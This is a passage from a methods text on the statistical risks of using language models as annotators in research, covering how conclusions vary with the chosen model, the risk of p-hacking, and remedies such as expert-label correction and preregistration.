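The new method did far better than any single model, but its intervals missed the expert result 14% of the time instead of 5%. Correlated errors are a likely reason. When errors may not be independent, Egami and Shin recommend collecting a small random sample of expert labels. Researchers can use the sample to test for independence directly. They can also use it to correct the result, as in design-based supervised learning, whether or not the errors are independent.

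### Conclusions that depend on the judge

Without correction, a study's conclusion can depend on the choice of judge. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, reanalysed a trial of a reading programme in which trained raters had scored pupils' essays. The programme's effect was 0.44 with the human scores and ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with scores from eight language models. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones (0.73) gave a modest effect, while the largest effect among the models came from one with a correlation of 0.65.

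In their second example, they tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. Human labels showed that it does, but two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

A simulation in the same paper shows how this can happen. The true effect of a drug on side effects was 1.0. An annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators with about 94% accuracy gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, because one missed more side effects among treated patients and the other missed more among untreated ones. These differential errors biased the estimates more than the less accurate annotator's random errors did.

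Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem on a larger scale. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science research, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the models' labels produced a significant effect where human labels showed none, or if they missed or reversed an effect that human labels showed. The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

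These models are old now, and the 31% includes cases in which the result was barely significant with one set of labels and barely missed significance with the other. Using a second group of human raters would also cause some of those changes in significance. But higher accuracy did little to prevent wrong conclusions. On some tasks, models with an F1 score above 0.93 still led to them more than half the time. High agreement between the human raters did not predict a lower risk either.

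Researchers could easily manipulate results deliberately through their choice of model and instructions. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a significant effect. The figure was still 70% with only the seven best models.

Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies. Mixing human and model labels without correction left false positives at 30% to 38%, while using 100 human labels alone reduced them to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false positives, but they missed many more real effects than the uncorrected mixtures. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a weak judge saved little expert time.

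### Fixing the analysis in advance

To avoid choosing an analysis for its results, researchers usually *preregister* it by publishing the plan before the data exist. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that this fails with automated judges because the texts and the model already exist. A researcher can privately try many instructions and then preregister the one that gave the desired result.

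One proposal is to preregister everything except the final model, and then use the first suitable model released afterwards. This was tested on two questions with known answers, including how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none). When a set of instructions produced a false result with one model, the same instructions did not produce it with the next model in about 73% of cases. More than a quarter of the false results therefore persisted, and the new model may also rate poorly.

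A study with an expert sample has a simpler option. Before the pharmacists rate the main sample, the researcher can choose the judge and its instructions in a pilot, preferably with response sets instead of forced choices, and preregister them. The preregistration should also specify the model version, the sampling probabilities, the correction formula, and how to handle answers the judge refuses to rate. The correction removes most of the bias that a badly chosen judge would cause. But a researcher who calculates corrected results with 18 judges can still pick one that happens to be significant, so the researcher has to choose the judge before collecting the expert ratings. The paper can then report results from other judges beside the main one, as Yang and Wang recommend.
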